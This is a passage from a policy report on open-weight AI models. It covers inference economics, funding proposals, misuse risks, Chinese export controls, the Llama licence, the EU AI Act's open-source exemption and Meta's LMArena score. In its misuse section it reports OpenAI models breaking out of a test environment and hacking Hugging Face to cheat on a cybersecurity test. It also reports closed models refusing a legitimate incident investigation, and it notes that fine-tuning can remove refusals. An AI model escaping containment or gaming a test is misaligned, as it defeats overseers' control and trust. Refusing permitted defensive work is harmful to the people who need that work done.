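| 8 bits | 1 | 2.8 terabytes | 10 |
| Kimi K3 as released | about 0.56 | 1.56 terabytes | 6 |

Even the released version would fill the memory of nearly a hundred laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

Six chips would leave little room for anything besides the weights. While a model answers, it stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and each conversation needs separate memory for them. The eight chips on which Nvidia tested Kimi K3 have 2.3 terabytes in total, which leaves about 740 gigabytes after loading the weights. Real figures vary a good deal, but suppose a long conversation takes 10 gigabytes and renting a chip costs $6 an hour. The machine can then handle 74 such conversations at a time and costs $48 an hour, or about $420,000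 a year. A 75th person has to wait until somebody finishes or the host rents more chips.

An hour on those chips therefore fails both tests, because one person's use leaves less for others and the host can turn away anyone who does not pay. While the machine has spare capacity, it can serve another user without displacing anyone, like a half-empty cinema, but that capacity still depends on hardware and electricity that somebody pays for.

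Most people will use a model of this size through a host, because the machine costs $48 an hour for one person but 65 cents each when 74 people share it. But a host's customers have only service access, so they give up the main advantage of open weights for trust. Small models avoid this problem because people can run them on machines they already own. Krikorian notes that many of the two million open models on Hugging Face run on a laptop.

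Releasing a model's weights makes inference cheaper. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model, so competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Customers of a closed model may also have to pay a markup that its owner can charge because no one else has the model.

### Who pays for the next model

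Cheap hosting benefits users but makes it harder for developers to recover the cost of training. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a model, publishes the weights and also sells access to it. The developer expects to sell 500 million batches of a million word fragments, each costing $1 to compute, so it has to charge $2 a batch to recover its investment. Another host can download the weights and charge $1.05. The developer then has to match that price or lose its customers, and either way it does not recover the $500 million.

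So open models have the usual funding problem of public goods, since even competitors benefit from the training without contributing to its cost. Krikorian, citing Mozilla's own report, says that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but receive about 4 per cent of the money. Part of that gap comes from the low prices that make open models attractive, so it does not show that their developers are losing money. But some open-weight developers have had difficulty raising capital because the economics look worse when the weights are free, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

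Companies release weights anyway when doing so helps them get something else, such as users or sales of other products. Uren quotes a director at Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, who told an interviewer in 2025 that it was necessary to be open "right now" for people to use its models. Nvidia can give a model away and sell the chips. Such motives can support releases for years, but a developer that has won enough customers, or found a better way to win them, can keep its next weights private without breaking any promise.

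Several proposals would pay developers more directly. Hedlin wants the American government to commit in advance to buying open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, paying only on delivery. Hedlin thinks this would take tens of billions of dollars. The Manhattan Institute instead proposes giving the leading American companies the antitrust protection they want in order to cooperate against security threats. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. The companies, rather than taxpayers, would pay for these releases, using what they earn elsewhere.

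### The proposal for public AI

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that paying for models is only part of the problem. They describe weights alone as "inert" until somebody supplies the chips, further training, software and maintenance that make them useful. They therefore call powerful models impure public goods and compare them to a library whose freely available books are a public good, but whose catalogue is so large that readers have to hire a guide.

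Their remedy is public AI. Governments would fund inference and further training as well as the initial training, and publicly accountable institutions such as universities and national laboratories would host and maintain the models. Researchers and communities outside the large companies would get access, and private developers would make commitments about openness and safety. Some of this already exists. Sweden trained its GPT-SW3 model because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish and other Nordic languages, and the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States lets researchers study open models without buying the hardware to run them.

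Tan and colleagues respond to the objection that the market already provides cheap access by arguing that a company can withdraw a service, and that being able to use a chatbot gives nobody a say in how it is run. In response to the view that volunteers and non-profits will catch up, they cite download figures from Hugging Face. In May 2025, people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1-8B about six million times a month, compared with 900,000 for the non-profit Pythia and 29,000 for OLMo 2-7B. They concede that public projects can be slow, wasteful and captured by special interests, but cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as successes.

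A GPS signal is a true public good because any number of receivers can use it at once, whereas astronomers have to compete for observing time on Hubble. Publicly funded inference would be like Hubble time. A government could make it free, but an hour on the chips used by one person would be unavailable to everyone else, so someone would have to decide who gets it. Funding inference may still be worthwhile, as it is for school meals and libraries. But the economic theory of public goods more directly supports paying for the next set of weights, which everyone could then use.

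Tan and colleagues also underestimate the objection that commercial hosting already works. They reply that hosting companies can disappear and licences can change. But if one host drops an open model, another can usually take it up, which is a large part of what a release achieves. The better argument for public inference is that some users cannot pay even the cost of computing, and hosts have little reason to serve a small language or give researchers access to a model's internal numbers. Tan and colleagues admit that companies such as Meta would also benefit if the public paid to run their models.

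### Misuse that nobody can exclude or undo

If a developer cannot exclude people from a model's benefits, people who want to do harm can use the model too. Some of that harm would be what economists call a public bad, because it would meet the same tests as a public good. In an epidemic, for example, one person's exposure to the danger does not reduce the danger to others, and hardly anyone can opt out.

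Anthropic makes this objection briefly in its statement, arguing that safeguards are hard to apply to open weights, that nobody can monitor how people use them, and that the developer cannot withdraw them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks in more detail. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and one person who does this can pass the altered version to thousands. Even harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens safeguards. If the developer publishes a fix for a flaw, each user decides whether to install it. Z.ai helped write the framework and releases open-weight models itself, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate these risks.

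Krikorian replies that a company's power to cut people off does less than it seems to, because it comes from the company's contract with its customers, and the people Amodei fears were never customers. This argument holds once attackers can get an equally capable open model, but not before. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyberattack skills. During those months, an attacker who wants the most capable model has to steal it or become a customer, and the company can refuse or catch at least some of those who try.

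Another reply is that defenders need the same models. The best evidence for this is a July incident that Uren describes. Some OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own hardware, so it did not have to send sensitive data to another company. It went through more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what it said would usually take days.

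This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, but it comes from computer security, where a defender can often repair a weakness in days. Amodei's main example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. If he is right, a single open release could be a net benefit to computer security and still do net harm in biology.

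The cost of inference offers some protection against misuse. Tse and colleagues think the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mostly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes expensive hardware and expertise. So the expense that keeps Kimi K3 from many researchers also keeps it from many criminals, though this protection will weaken as chips improve and smaller models become more capable. A public inference host could keep this protection by refusing users and watching for abuse, as sellers of closed models do, but it could not stop people from misusing open models on their own chips.

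The two sides also differ about when to act. The industry letter favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for a closed model, which a company can withdraw after something goes wrong, but open weights can't be withdrawn, so waiting for demonstrated harm may mean acting too late. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers set stricter limits before release, and Amodei wants mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities. Such tests would have to examine what a model can do without its safeguards, because somebody will remove them. It helps a little that open models lag behind closed ones, because tests on closed models give some months' warning of what open models may soon be able to do.

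Tests are only useful if developers have to take them. Krikorian points out that most of the companies releasing the strongest open weights are outside Washington's reach. Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, since they threaten China too. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making access to the American market conditional on passing, which would give foreign developers a reason to submit their models. But if one of them released a model that failed, American businesses would stop using it while attackers could still download it, which is the same weakness Amodei saw in a ban.

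## China's offer of open models as an international public good

Many of the developers outside the US government's control are Chinese, and Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models. The Chinese government calls AI an international public good, but its main official texts contain no promise to keep publishing weights. In October 2026, it proposed rules that would give it more say over which models leave the country.

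### Openness and security in the official texts

Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind" in its opening lines. China released the plan at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to LINE Today, Premier Li Qiang said, a little more cautiously, that AI "should become" such a good, and that China would share more open-source technology.

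The plan proposes a cross-border open-source community and the sharing of technical documents. But it limits the promise to "the open flow of non-sensitive technical resources", which leaves each government to decide what is sensitive. It also calls for risk tests and for ways to trace AI services to prevent their misuse.

President Xi Jinping opened the next conference on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, set out four principles. The first was that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The second was that they should "ensure that AI is secure and controllable", with laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep it under human control.

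Xi also said that China was "always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI". His examples were a United Nations resolution, several Chinese plans and initiatives, and a new international organisation, but no models. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places, regional cooperation centres, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. A training place is a private good in the economic sense, because two people cannot take the same one. The warning system is closer to a club good if China chooses the 30 countries.

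Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese government wants both open models and control over them, knows that the two can conflict, and has not decided how to balance them. Some commentators took the line about open source as a decision to keep releasing weights whatever the risk, but Webster argues that they read too much into it. The Chinese wording goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, written before anyone had built a large language model, and originally meant sharing technology in general. Xi has also paired development with security since at least 2014, and China's main regulation on generative AI requires "equal emphasis" on both.

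The organisation Xi mentioned is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* lists 29 initial signatories, all non-Western, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries. WAICO's early work will be training, cooperation centres and support for open-source projects, and the paper predicts that China will pay for much of it. The paper also notes that neither Xi's speech, the conference chair's statement nor the announcement founding WAICO explicitly committed China to open-source models.

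### What the companies and the state gain

Analysts most often explain China's offer of open models as a way to gain adoption abroad. One analyst thinks open models let Beijing extend its technology to countries that have no advanced AI and win their support. There is good evidence of adoption. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese models have become more popular abroad since DeepSeek's R1 because they are cheap and improving. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese open-weight models as spreading around the world, and lists openness alongside performance among developers' main considerations when choosing a model. This evidence shows that releasing weights wins users, which is a reason to release them, but it doesn't show that the state planned this.

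The evidence that open models bring in cloud revenue is weaker. Webster says only that people who use Alibaba's Qwen models "might" send more business to Chinese cloud companies. The argument fits Alibaba, which rents out computing power, better than it fits DeepSeek. Since anyone can host an open model, a customer who likes Qwen can run it on an American cloud.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, responds, as He reports, that giving away the weights costs DeepSeek little because running a large model cheaply is hard and DeepSeek is better at it than its imitators. Take the earlier example of a developer that spends $500 million on training and faces a rival host charging $1.05 a batch. If the developer can compute a batch for 60 cents instead of a dollar, it can match the rival's price and still make 45 cents. On 500 million batches, that comes to $225 million, less than half of what it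 spent on training. It would need to sell about 1.1 billion batches to break even. So Liang's argument works if openness brings in many more customers, or if training is much cheaper than in the example.

A shortage of chips may also encourage Chinese companies to release open models. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, and Webster points out that they struggle to serve users while training their next models. If a company publishes its weights, others can serve some of those users on their own chips. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a company with more customers than its chips can serve could raise its prices instead.

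Prestige probably mattered more to the start-ups. Webster thinks others learned from the attention DeepSeek received in January 2025 that an open release attracts investors and talented staff. DeepSeek itself reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026 (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). Those investors may have cared more about its models' quality and price than about whether anyone could download them.

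Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies that charge high prices for closed ones. An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *Open-source genie to be let out of bottle* (2026), welcomes this pressure. It says that American companies' talk of safety protects "a lucrative business model", and that Chinese models reportedly hold the top five places worldwide for requests from third-party software. But it also warns Chinese companies to prepare for an American "open-source offensive". A second supplier would add to the public good, so treating it as a competitor suggests that market share matters to China Daily at least as much as access.

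Most of these motives are strongest for a company that is behind, because it still needs attention and users. A leader already has both, and has more to lose if rivals can study its work. He expects Chinese companies to become more protective if they catch up, and sees early signs of this in the state's actions, including forcing the cancellation of Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus.

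### Singapore's choice of Qwen

The best-known government-backed project to build on a Chinese model is Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia. AI Singapore, a national programme, trained the first version from scratch in 2023 and built later ones on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

AI Singapore built on Qwen3 for mostly practical reasons. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on text in 119 languages and dialects, which gave AI Singapore a better start in languages that American developers had often neglected. Alibaba also helped with further training on Southeast Asian text. A compressed version runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, so a school or small company can use it without renting chips. Few companies would pay to train a large model from scratch for speakers of Burmese or Tamil, but fine-tuning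 an existing one costs far less.

Private companies give similar reasons. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer service agent, and called the model fast and cheap. Hugging Face also had practical reasons for using GLM 5.2 after the July attack.

None of these users had to trust the Chinese government. AI Singapore can test whether a model writes good Thai, but it cannot learn from the weights what else Alibaba trained the model on or how Chinese content rules shaped its answers on politics. Its choice of Qwen is therefore good evidence that the model is useful in Southeast Asia, but weak evidence about whether it can be trusted in other ways.

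### Models already released and models still to come

Neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can take back the copies of Qwen3 that AI Singapore has stored. The claim that such copies are a public good is about as strong for Chinese models as for any others.

Each release is a separate decision, so a company that has published the weights of one model can withhold those of the next. Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen3 models in 2025 but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has published some models but keeps its main Doubao models closed. In the United States, Meta has also started keeping models closed. A company can do this for commercial reasons, without being ordered to.

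The Chinese government can also restrict releases. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June 2026 between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). They discussed options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In August, Webster inferred that officials had not considered DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they could have blocked the release of any of them.

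Webster doubted that fear of dissidents using open models would change their minds, because people in China still have to reach others through platforms that check users' identities and monitor what they write. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were more likely to change their minds.

That guess looks good so far. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find security flaws. But it covers much more than cyberattacks. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, it would also ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important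 data". Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover agents that serve national defence and core government work.

For open models, a lot depends on how a company sends its technology abroad. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, relay the commerce ministry's explanation:

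| What a company does | How the draft treats it |
|---|---|
| Shares technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls |
| Releases restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model elsewhere abroad | Counts as a technology export, so it needs a licence |
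| Sells access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a connection for other software | Not a technology export |

The ministry says that companies will receive an automatic licence almost as soon as they report an export, and that most AI technology will stay free to export. The draft is therefore lenient toward open source, but it is more lenient toward closed services, because a company that sells a model's answers keeps the weights. The White House's August framework did roughly the opposite by leaving open models alone.

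The draft also offers easier terms for some technology exports between WAICO members, such as exports for training and shared projects. That may help poorer countries, but it makes access depend partly on whether a country has joined WAICO, which is not the case for an open release on Hugging Face.

Companies had to start registering certain exports on the day the draft appeared, before the list was final. A week later Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones, according to Cailianshe's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). A start-up founder told Cailianshe that companies had previously held back because they had to guess where the limits were, and that a clear procedure could lead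 to more releases. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that the weights of Z.ai's newest GLM model were available to download.

The ministries gave the public until 15 November to comment on the draft. The draft would not stop the flow of open models, and the early registrations suggest that Beijing wants it to continue. But it would give officials a routine point at which to say no. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, makes the same point, saying that Beijing isn't shutting off the outflow "but is making clear that it can".

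Under the rules on data, whether a company may export a model could depend on what data it used to train the model, so officials will have reason to ask about that data. People who download the weights have the same interest in knowing but no comparable power to demand an answer.

### What the United Nations means by a digital public good

The United Nations uses a similar term, "digital public goods", in a more specific sense. The Secretary-General's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020) describes them as open-source software, open data, open AI models, open standards and open content that respect privacy and other laws, do no harm, and help to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals. These goals are the UN's targets on matters such as poverty, health and education.

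The Digital Public Goods Alliance, whose founders include UNICEF and the governments of Norway and Sierra Leone, keeps a register of products that qualify. A product has to meet nine requirements:

1. It is relevant to at least one of the Sustainable Development Goals.
2. It has an approved open licence.
3. Its ownership is clear.
4. It does not depend on a closed component that users cannot replace.
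5. It has documentation.
6. Users can get their non-personal data out of it in a usable format.
7. It complies with privacy and other applicable laws.
8. It follows recognised standards and good practice.
9. Its makers have designed it to prevent harm.

The Alliance has asked for AI systems to have openly licensed training data as well as an open model and open code. This is stricter than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which accepts a detailed description of data that a developer cannot share. The Alliance reasons that people in another country can't properly adapt a system, or check it for bias, if they don't know what data it was trained on.

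Kimi K3 would fail the Alliance's test on training data alone, as would most open-weight models from any country, including Llama and gpt-oss. Weights can pass the economic test even if their training is kept secret, but the Alliance also considers whether a model is good for the public and whether outsiders can understand it.

China's official phrase falls somewhere between the two. Its moral appeal comes from the UN's idea, and He notes that China ties WAICO closely to the UN. But the phrase has no list of requirements, so nobody can show whether a particular model qualifies.

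### A useful gift and a risky habit

The case for accepting the models doesn't depend on China's motives. Someone in Jakarta who gets a good translation from SEA-LION benefits just as much even if Alibaba released Qwen to sell cloud services. Many public goods exist because somebody powerful wanted them for other reasons. The United States built GPS for its armed forces and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, but drivers and farmers around the world have benefited greatly from it.

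GPS also shows why governments worry about such gifts. Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, partly to avoid relying on one controlled by another country's government. Open weights are safer in one respect, because every existing copy of Qwen would keep running unchanged if Beijing stopped all new releases, whereas receivers that use only GPS would stop working at once if Washington switched it off.

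A cut-off would cause trouble later, as the models' knowledge goes out of date and competitors with newer models pull ahead. The Straits Times suggests that it could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese AI industry, because these foreign users have turned to Chinese models as an alternative to Silicon Valley.

Free models can also weaken other countries' ability to develop alternatives. If a government is considering spending $200 million on its own model and a better one is free, it makes sense to use the free one and spend the money on hospitals. If the same choice makes sense every year for a decade, the country may save a great deal of money but have nobody left who knows how to train a large model. This could happen even if China did not intend it.

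Singapore's experience suggests that this danger is manageable. AI Singapore trained a model from scratch and has since moved between American and Chinese ones. Fine-tuning changes only one model's weights, so the programme has to repeat that work after each move, but it can reuse its training texts and tests. Gradient Flow similarly advises businesses to keep a backup provider and stop assuming that every future Chinese model will have downloadable weights.

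A backup helps only while someone else is publishing models of similar quality. The American open-source push, which China Daily describes as a threat to Chinese companies, is therefore good for the people who use those companies' models.

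## The Llama licence and the European exemption for open-source models

For several years Meta was the leading American publisher of open-weight models, which it called open source. Its Llama licence gave most people broad rights for free, but withheld those rights from the largest technology companies and, for Llama 4, from developers based in the European Union. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some of its duties, so whether such a licence counts as open source is a legal question there.

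### What the MIT and Llama licences permit

Copyright law normally forbids people to copy or adapt someone else's program, and a licence permits it on certain conditions. It is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, because a training program computes them rather than a person writing them. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), people accept the terms by clicking a button or by using the model, so Meta can treat the terms as a contract as well as a copyright licence.

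DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for its own software in the 1980s. The licence is less than 200 words long.

| | MIT licence | Llama 4 licence |
|---|---|---|
| **Use** | Anyone, for any purpose | Free for most people, within Meta's use policy |
| **Modification** | Anyone may modify the work | Licensees may modify the model and own their changes |
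| **Redistribution** | Anyone may share or sell copies that include the copyright notice and licence text | Licensees may share copies, but must include the agreement and a notice, and display "Built with Llama" |
| **User threshold** | None | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, which Meta may refuse |
| **Use policy** | None | Bans spam, impersonation, fake reviews and passing off output as human, among other things |
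| **Termination** | No clause | Meta may end the licence after a breach, and the licensee must delete the model |
| **Warranty** | None | None |

The threshold of 700 million monthly users affects very few companies. Meta counts users in the month before a version's release, so a start-up that passes the threshold later keeps its rights to Llama 4. When Meta set the same threshold for Llama 2, Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals.

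A lesser-known clause requires anyone who uses Llama or its answers to train a model, and then distributes that model, to begin its name with "Llama". This would apply even to a laboratory that fine-tuned Qwen, a Chinese model, on a few thousand Llama answers and released the result. Kimi K3's licence has attribution terms too. Outsiders can learn something about a model's origins from such terms, but only if the developer complies, and developers who want to hide those origins have the least reason to comply.

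Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence's rights to multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies based there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released were multimodal. A company in Lyon could use a product that someone else had built on Llama 4, but it had no permission to download the weights and build its own.

### No promises about origin or behaviour

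A warranty is a legally binding promise about what someone is getting. Both licences supply the work "as is" and disclaim all warranties, as free software licences normally do. The warranties Meta disclaims include fitness for a particular purpose, title (a promise that the model was Meta's to give) and non-infringement (a promise that it did not violate anybody else's rights). The last two are the closest a licence would come to a promise about where a model came from. Meta also makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether the model suits their purpose, and licensees must cover Meta's losses if a third party brings a claim over their use of Llama.

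The disclaimers are reasonable for something people get for free. A student who posts a program online could not afford to insure every hospital that installs it. In most legal systems, a disclaimer also does not protect someone who deliberately deceives. But a permissive licence does not help answer any of the five questions about trust. Alder, the imaginary company that lied about its model's origin and trained it to give false answers on cue, could publish the model under the MIT licence. Its users would have more freedom than Meta's, but the licence would give them no more reason to believe the model card.

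### The definition of open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation that approves software licences, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. A system meets the definition only if people are free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. To make that possible, the developer must publish the weights, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and information about the training data.

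In its announcement, the Open Source Initiative asks developers for enough information about their training data for a skilled person to build a largely equivalent system from the same or similar material. Developers do not have to publish the data itself. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* reported that Mozilla and EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory behind Pythia, endorsed this definition of open-source AI.

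The security technologist Bruce Schneier called the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI "terrible" in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024). He argues that training data is a neural network's source code, because developers use it to program the model, so a definition that lets them keep the data secret makes no sense. He suspects that companies wanting both secrecy and the "open source" label had captured the Initiative.

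The Initiative's answer is partly legal. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patients' records but not to publish them, so if open-source models had to come with all their training data, nobody could make one from such records. Schneier quotes this answer and asks why people shouldn't just call such a model "open weights". The Initiative also argues, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, while proprietary developers could still train on everything else.

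Other critics objected to the definition for nearly the opposite reason. Meta, which would have had to disclose far more about its data, said it disagreed and that there was no single definition of open-source AI. RedMonk's *From Open Source to AI* (2024) opposed applying the term to AI at all, arguing that it was coined for one narrow kind of thing and that software differs from an AI system as apples differ from an apple pie. Peter Zaitsev, the founder of the database company Percona, told ITPro that the Initiative should have described a spectrum of openness instead of setting one standard for everybody.

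Schneier is right that the data largely determines what the model does, but the data is less like source code for someone who wants to read or change the model. Nobody can look up a model's rule about medical advice, for example, in trillions of words of text. Most people who adapt a model fine-tune its weights, because retraining it from edited data would cost far too much, so the weights may be enough for someone who only wants to adapt a model.

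They are not enough for someone who wants to check the developer's account, and Schneier's objection is much stronger here, because a description of the data is one more statement by the developer. Alder could describe its licensed books in detail, leave out the pirated ones, and appear to meet the definition. A skilled person who followed the description would get a somewhat different model, but would struggle to tell whether the difference came from a lie or from ordinary variation between training runs.

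### Open-washing

Open-washing means calling a model open or open source while withholding something people normally expect the term to include. Llama is the standard example. Announcing Llama 2 in July 2023, Mark Zuckerberg praised open source for letting many more developers build with new technology. Meta released the weights but not the training data. Axios' *"Open" software needs an AI rethink* (2024) explained that Meta used the label because the model was available free of charge, including for commercial use. In February 2024 the Allen Institute for AI published a model with all its training data, so releasing the data was possible, at least for a smaller model.

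Llama 4 was no more open. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers publish, found an adequate model card but no datasheet describing the training data, no scientific paper and no licence that the Open Source Initiative recognises. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta discloses that it used public and licensed data along with material from its own services, including public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with its chatbot. This is not detailed enough to show whether a particular book or test question was in the data.

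In Meta's defence, there was no agreed definition of open-source AI when it started using the phrase, and people still disagree about what the definition should require for data. But this doesn't excuse the user threshold, because the Initiative's 1998 definition of open-source software already ruled out licences that discriminate against particular people, groups or uses. The Llama licence would have failed that test even if Meta had published all its data. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) therefore seems right to say that the new definition is most useful for showing what is not open source.

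### The exemption in the AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that put such models on the European market under their own name. Uploading a model's weights to a public site counts as putting the model on the market. Article 53 exempts a provider from some of these duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and information on how to use the model. Article 54 has a matching exemption for companies outside the EU.

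| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
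| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

According to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), developers of open-source models must still publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy, because a release does not necessarily reveal much about the data or about how the developer respected copyright.

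The rest of the exemption is harder to defend on grounds of transparency. It waives documentation of how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and an outsider can't recover the history of its training from the weights. Lawmakers reasoned that a model is already highly transparent if its weights, architecture and instructions are public. Their other reason, that open-source models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, supports the exemption better. Writing formal documentation is a minor expense for Meta, but it could stop a university from releasing a model.

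The guidelines require a licence to grant the rights to obtain, use, modify and distribute the model without payment. Several conditions disqualify a licence, including restricting use to research or non-commercial purposes and requiring a separate licence from companies whose monthly users exceed a set number. Llama's licence has a clause of the latter kind, with a threshold of 700 million, though the Commission doesn't name Meta. The exclusion of European developers is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's requirement that anyone interested be able to obtain the model, without unfair discrimination by country of origin.

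It is less clear whether Llama's use policy rules out the exemption. The guidelines allow restrictions that protect safety, security or fundamental rights, provided they are proportionate and do not single out particular users. A ban on impersonating people might qualify, but a ban on spam is more doubtful because the guidelines require a significant risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on them, so a developer that copied Llama's user threshold would take a risk by claiming the exemption.

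No licence exempts a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per active weight for each word fragment. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* gives 17 billion active weights and about 40 trillion fragments, so:

6 × (17 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 × 10²⁴

This is less than half the threshold, so Scout would probably avoid the systemic-risk duties. Whether Meta has to write the documentation would then depend on Scout's licence.

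The guidelines also let a developer that distils a small model from a larger one exclude the larger model's training computation from the small model's total. The small model can therefore get much of its ability from a very large one and still stay under the threshold, although the Commission can classify it as a systemic risk on other evidence.

The exemption survived this year's changes to the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) summarises the amendment, which took effect on 27 July and mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The European Union's text of the amendment changes none of the articles between Article 50 and Article 56, and the consolidated version of the Act that Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces still contains the exemption.

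Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A false training summary could now lead to a large fine, which gives people some reason to believe a summary even though they still can't check it against the weights. The Commission can ask for more than the summary, but it has to keep trade secrets confidential, so it may learn things about an open-weight model that the people who download it never will.

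### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and announced that Maverick, the larger of the two models, had scored 1417 on LMArena. Visitors to this website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks models by these votes. Maverick's score placed it second. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", but many readers took it for the score of the model they could download.

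People who ran the downloaded model soon noticed that it did not write the long, chatty, emoji-filled answers that the version on LMArena had written. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what voters had preferred. It said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to voters, and it changed its rules. It then tested the public version, which came in 32nd.

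Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants and that this one, optimised for chat, also happened to do well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He attributed complaints about uneven quality to hosts still adjusting their software.

The public weights helped because everyone could compare the same fixed model with the advertised one, and Meta couldn't quietly replace it with a better version after the complaints began. But the weights were only partly responsible for revealing the difference. Meta had itself disclosed the experimental version, though not prominently, and LMArena could have run the same comparison on a closed model that Meta sold through a service.

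Outsiders could not use the weights alone to settle the more serious accusation, that Meta had trained on test questions. They would have needed the training data, and they could not examine the experimental version because Meta did not release it. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This supports the complaint about presentation, but it isn't evidence that Meta trained on the tests.

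### What Meta releases now

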